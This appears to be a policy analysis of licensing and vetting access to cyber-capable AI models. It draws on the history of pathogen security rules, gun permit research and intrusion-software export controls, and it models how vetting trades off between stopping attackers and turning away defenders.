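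In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria. The supplier sold only to laboratories, but he got an account by faxing false information on a forged letterhead. Staff became suspicious when he phoned to complain about a delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. Morse explains in *Pathogen Security* (2015) that no law had prohibited him from acquiring them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

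Congress responded with a law in 1996. The resulting rules made laboratories register if they sent or received listed pathogens, but not if they only kept them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, but the list it received was probably incomplete. Under laws passed in 2001 and 2002, laboratories must register to possess a listed pathogen, and everyone who needs access must pass an FBI records check. The laws bar fugitives, people with serious convictions and several other groups from access.

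Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and 88 possible losses. Investigators confirmed only one loss, among 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed that sample. This record is reassuring, but it does not prove that the checks prevented thefts, because thefts may have been very rare before the checks began and laboratories can report only the thefts they notice.

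The checks have two weaknesses that matter for AI. The spores in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, and a records check does little to stop a trusted insider who has never been in trouble. Laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens must now keep assessing their staff after approving them. Unlike smallpox, many listed pathogens occur in nature, so Morse thinks the rules may be of limited benefit for them. A closed AI model is more like smallpox because its maker can control who has it, while an open-weight model is more like a pathogen that people can find outside the laboratory.

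### What the pathogen rules cost researchers

In a 2010 study, which Morse summarises, Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much the rules hindered legitimate research. They counted the papers scientists published per $1 million of funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they included *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
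|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

If the productivity of anthrax research had fallen only as fast as that of *Klebsiella* research, it would have produced about 11 papers per $1 million instead of 3. Ebola research would have produced about 9 instead of 6. These gaps are large, but Morse doubts that the rules fully explain them. The study did not account for changes in the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. Funding also grew quickly after 2001, and the total number of papers rose.

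Interviews make it more plausible that the rules caused some of the loss. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, scientists describe spending research money on guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said she got clearance for a top-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. A newcomer in 2010 needed six to nine months just to enter the less secure laboratory where training began. Some of that delay came from the Army's own rules.

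The rules did not give a few established institutions control of the field. Dias and colleagues found that more institutions took part after 2002 and that new scientists entered, although many did not stay. Generous funding probably helped, so a permit for security testers might have a different effect without a subsidy. Morse cites a later survey in which 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. Respondents considered the security check the most effective part of the rules.

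The scheme has since shrunk. At the end of 2012 it covered more than 400 facilities and over 13,000 people. At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs it, counted 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. Only three organisations applied to join that year. Compliance costs may have discouraged some laboratories, but others may have lost funding or stopped needing the pathogens.

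### Permits to buy a gun

Americans who buy a gun from a private seller can often avoid a background check. Some states have closed this gap by requiring a check at every sale. Others make buyers get a permit first, which usually means applying in person to a law enforcement agency that searches state as well as federal records.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) used difference-in-differences to compare permit laws with point-of-sale checks that require no permit, in 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Permit laws were associated with an 18.3% fall in firearm homicides, while checks without a permit were associated with no fall. In a state with 300 firearm homicides a year, an 18.3% fall would mean about 55 fewer deaths, with a margin of error from about 6 to 96.

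Siegel also looked at homicides committed without a gun. If states with permit laws had just been becoming less violent overall, these should have fallen too, but they showed no clear change. This supports the view that the permits themselves made a difference.

There are still good reasons for doubt. Only seven states had permit laws covering all firearms, and their firearm homicide rates were already much lower than in other states. In about half of these seven, the rate had been changing at a moderately different pace from that in other states just before the law. Siegel accepts that states may pass permit laws when gun deaths are already falling.

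Repeals are another test, because deaths should rise when a state abolishes an effective permit law. Missouri repealed its handgun permit law in 2007. Siegel cites research by McCourt and colleagues linking the permit laws in Missouri and Connecticut to lower firearm homicide rates.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for handgun licensing laws is. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) describes existing research as showing that these laws reduce homicides, suicides and mass shootings. RAND (2026), a research organisation, is more cautious. After reviewing 207 studies of gun policies, it is more confident than before that permit laws "may reduce" homicides. The Trace (2024) reported that an earlier RAND review had found limited evidence of an effect on mass shootings. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science*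 says the evidence on many gun policies is inadequate, partly because their effects are hard to measure.

If gun permits work, they do so even though people can also get guns illegally. A permit for AI models might likewise prevent some attacks even if attackers could still get the tools. But someone who wants an illegal gun has to find a seller and risk arrest, and the seller can hand over each gun only once, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model as often as they like. A delay may also prevent some killings committed in a moment of anger, but a ransomware gang can plan an attack for weeks.

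### Export rules on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to control hacking tools directly. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for creating and operating "intrusion software". In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its version, which would have required companies to get a licence to export these tools, or the technology for developing intrusion software, to any country except Canada.

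Security researchers objected that the proposal covered much of their ordinary work. A researcher might have needed a licence to explain to a German software company how an attacker could exploit a flaw in its product. Giving the same explanation to a foreign colleague in the next office could also have counted as an export. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

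The department did not adopt the proposal. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. A new American rule took effect in March 2022. Its exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send the tools to most countries without applying for a licence, but sets tighter limits for sanctioned countries and many foreign governments. A company cannot use the exception if it has reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

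The final rule therefore depends much more on the recipient and the owner's consent than the 2015 proposal did. A licensing law for AI could copy this approach, whereas the June 2026 export controls covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the episode is better evidence about the burden on defenders than about the effect on attackers, because the 2015 proposal never took effect and nobody could measure whether it stopped any attackers. American export rules also generally do not cover software that its author has published for anyone to download.

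### What vetting can detect

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved access to pathogens 4,210 times and barred 18 people, about 4 for every 1,000 decisions. Seven of the 18 were in the United States unlawfully, which does not mean they would have misused a pathogen.

So few refusals could mean that dangerous people do not apply because they expect to fail, that the check misses most of them, or that very few of them want access. Similarly, if a licensing authority for AI models refused only 0.4% of applicants, that rate would not show whether its check was deterring dangerous people or was useless.

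A records check can find only people whom the police have already caught, so it would miss a first-time offender or a spy with a clean identity. Harris's forged letterhead fooled the supplier, but his explanation of his plans did not. Talking to an applicant and calling the client might similarly reveal that a proposed penetration test makes no sense. This takes longer than checking a passport, and a well-prepared liar could still succeed.

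Gun research also suggests that the type of check matters. Siegel thinks permits may work better than checks at the point of sale because applicants must deal with the police and because state records show more offences, such as stalking. An AI licence based on a quick search of one database might have as little effect as the weaker gun laws.

AI companies can use their usage records to keep checking customers after approval, which gun shops can't do. They can stop an attack whether the customer lied in the application, became dishonest later or lost control of the account, so monitoring may prevent more harm than a longer application form.

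An independent body could measure how well the initial check works by submitting fake applications. If it sent 200 applications with forged client letters and the authority approved 60, the authority would have detected 70% of that kind of fraud. The body could also submit applications from real testers with unusual but honest careers and count how many the authority refused.

### A vetting calculation

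Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a cyber-permissive model, and 1% are attackers while the rest are defenders. If vetting rejects 80% of the attackers and 5% of the defenders, it turns away 80 attackers and 495 defenders. If half of the rejected attackers find an equally good tool elsewhere, vetting stops only 40. Vetting is then worthwhile only if stopping one attacker prevents more than about 12 times the harm caused by rejecting one defender (495 ÷ 40 ≈ 12.4).

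The general formula is:

Break-even ratio = (honest applicants × share wrongly refused) ÷ (attackers × share detected × share who find no equal tool)

These numbers are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change | Defenders refused | Attackers stopped | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 40 | 12.4 |
| 5% of applicants are malicious | 475 | 200 | 2.4 |
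| 0.1% of applicants are malicious | About 500 | 4 | 125 |
| Vetting rejects 1% of honest applicants | 99 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Vetting rejects 20% of attackers | 495 | 10 | 49.5 |
| No refused attacker finds an equal tool | 495 | 80 | 6.2 |
| 90% of refused attackers find an equal tool | 495 | 8 | 61.9 |

A ratio of 12.4 is not very hard to meet. If refusing a defender does $5,000 of harm on average, stopping an attacker has to prevent about $62,000 of harm, and one ransomware attack on a hospital can do far more than that. But if only 0.1% of applicants are malicious and 90% of those refused find an equal tool, the ratio rises to about 620, and stopping an attacker would have to prevent more than $3 million of harm.

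Which attackers vetting stops matters as much as how many it stops. Suppose 90 of the 100 are amateurs who would each do $10,000 of damage, and 10 are professionals who would each do $1 million. If vetting stops 36 amateurs and four professionals, it prevents about $4.4 million of damage. If every professional finds another tool and vetting stops 40 amateurs instead, it prevents only $400,000. The second outcome is more likely if professionals have better contacts and more patience than amateurs.

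Defenders can also find substitutes. If half of the 495 refused defenders got an equally good tool elsewhere, only about 248 would be worse off, and the break-even ratio would fall from 12.4 to 6.2. Good open-weight models therefore reduce both the benefit of vetting and the harm it does.

The same method can show what an exam would add. In the first example, vetting approves 9,405 honest applicants and 20 attackers. Suppose they must then all take an exam in hacking skill, and 10% of each group fail. The exam excludes about 940 more honest applicants and two more attackers, but one of those attackers finds another tool, so it stops only one. The result would be worse if attackers were better than average at hacking. The exam would therefore do almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, though it might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough accidents.

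### Open-weight models

The most uncertain number in the calculation is the share of refused attackers who can find an equally capable tool. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are generally some months behind the best closed ones. In security work, the gap varies by task.

The gap seems small when somebody gives the model the flawed code, as in Aisle's FreeBSD test. Schneier on Security notes that Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But models good at detecting real flaws may also report flaws in correct code, so an attacker might waste a lot of time on false leads.

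The gap may be much larger for writing exploits. According to the same essay, Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two. Neither model was open-weight, but the comparison shows how much models can improve in one generation. An attacker whose model is a few months behind may be able to do most routine jobs but hardly any of the hardest ones.

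Researchers could measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones directly, by running each new open-weight model on the simulated networks that AISI uses for closed models. If a closed model first solved a network in November and an open-weight one first did so the following May, the lag on that task would be six months. Researchers would have to give both models the same time and software, because a weaker model with better software might otherwise appear to have caught up.

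Many attackers do not seem to need the most capable models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and standard precautions could have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

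A licence for the strongest models would have stopped few of the attacks that relied on open models. Restricting the strongest models may still help, since attackers may be using old weaknesses partly because they cannot get a model that is good at finding new ones. If an open-weight model became good at this, the NCSC might start to see attacks on previously unknown flaws.

The software that directs the models is even harder to control. In September 2026, ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, acquired CyberStrikeAI, an open-source AI security-testing tool. The tool's instructions limited its use to systems that users owned or had permission to test, but criminals used it in real attacks. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the tool in November. By then, people had copied the project more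 than 1,300 times on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and some independent copies remained available. A licensing law passed after a tool's release would also have to deal with existing copies.

### Resold access and falling prices

Resellers let people use accounts at AI companies without the companies' permission. A licence could do more to limit this than to limit the use of open-weight models, because the AI company still runs the model and can close the account. Suppose that in the first example, 25 of the 80 refused attackers turn to open-weight models and 15 turn to resellers. If the company's monitoring cuts off 10 of those 15, and those 10 find no other way to get access, vetting stops 50 attackers instead of 40. The break-even ratio falls from 12.4 to 9.9.

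A licence could also make reselling more profitable, since buyers would pay more for an approved account that few people could get. The NCSC's report does not show that resellers offer cyber-permissive models. The resellers may be selling ordinary access to people who want to avoid paying full price or giving their names. If so, checking every customer's identity would do more to stop reselling than licensing a small group of testers.

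Price is another barrier that is disappearing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold a year. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on AISI's hardest network used about $50 of computing. At Epoch AI's rate, the same performance would cost about $3.85 after one year and 30 cents after two. The estimate is not specific to hacking, so the rate for hacking could be different.

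Cheaper attacks would matter most to victims who each bring an attacker little money. A criminal who expects to make $20 on average from attacking a dental practice would lose money at $50 an attack but profit at $3.85. A licence can still restrict access to a closed model that gets cheaper, so falling prices weaken a licence mainly when they also make a capable open-weight model cheap to run.

### Whether a delay is worth having

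Even if attackers will eventually get equal tools, supporters of licensing can argue that a delay is valuable. Suppose a new restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws that no open-weight model can, and open-weight models catch up six months later. If defenders repair 100 of these flaws a month, only 400 will be left for attackers to find with an open-weight model. If defenders repair 10 a month, 940 will be left, and the delay will have achieved little.

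A slow licensing process would use up the delay before attackers get an equivalent tool. Defenders who waited three months for a licence would have only three months to make repairs before attackers caught up. If they waited nine months, as some of Hensley's new colleagues did, attackers would have the equivalent tool first. Differential access is useful only if defenders receive the model early, so an authority that wanted to create a delay would need to approve most of them within days.

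The recent evidence on repairs is mixed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, with no comparable rise in attacks by 22 September. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that, as of 3 November, experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Some defenders were therefore using the time to fix flaws. But most of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had no known patch, and the NCSC's report later in November described attacks on weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed.

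A patch also protects nobody until people install it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest network, the NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and patch within hours. A large bank may be able to do that, but a hospital might have to test a patch for weeks to check that it does not disable a scanner. The hospital would therefore benefit more from a longer delay before attackers get the tools.

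Researchers could find out whether defenders use the delay by recording three dates for each serious flaw that a restricted model discovers: when the maker released a patch, when 90% of affected systems had installed it, and when an open-weight model could first find the flaw in the old code. Suppose the restricted model discovers 1,000 flaws, and open-weight models can find 300 of them within six months. If 90% of affected systems had already installed the patches for 240 of those 300, the delay would have given defenders time to deal with most of the danger. If only 20 had been patched that widely, restricting the model would mostly have postponed the attacks. Researchers should also compare organisations that had early access with similar ones that did not, because some patches would have come out anyway.
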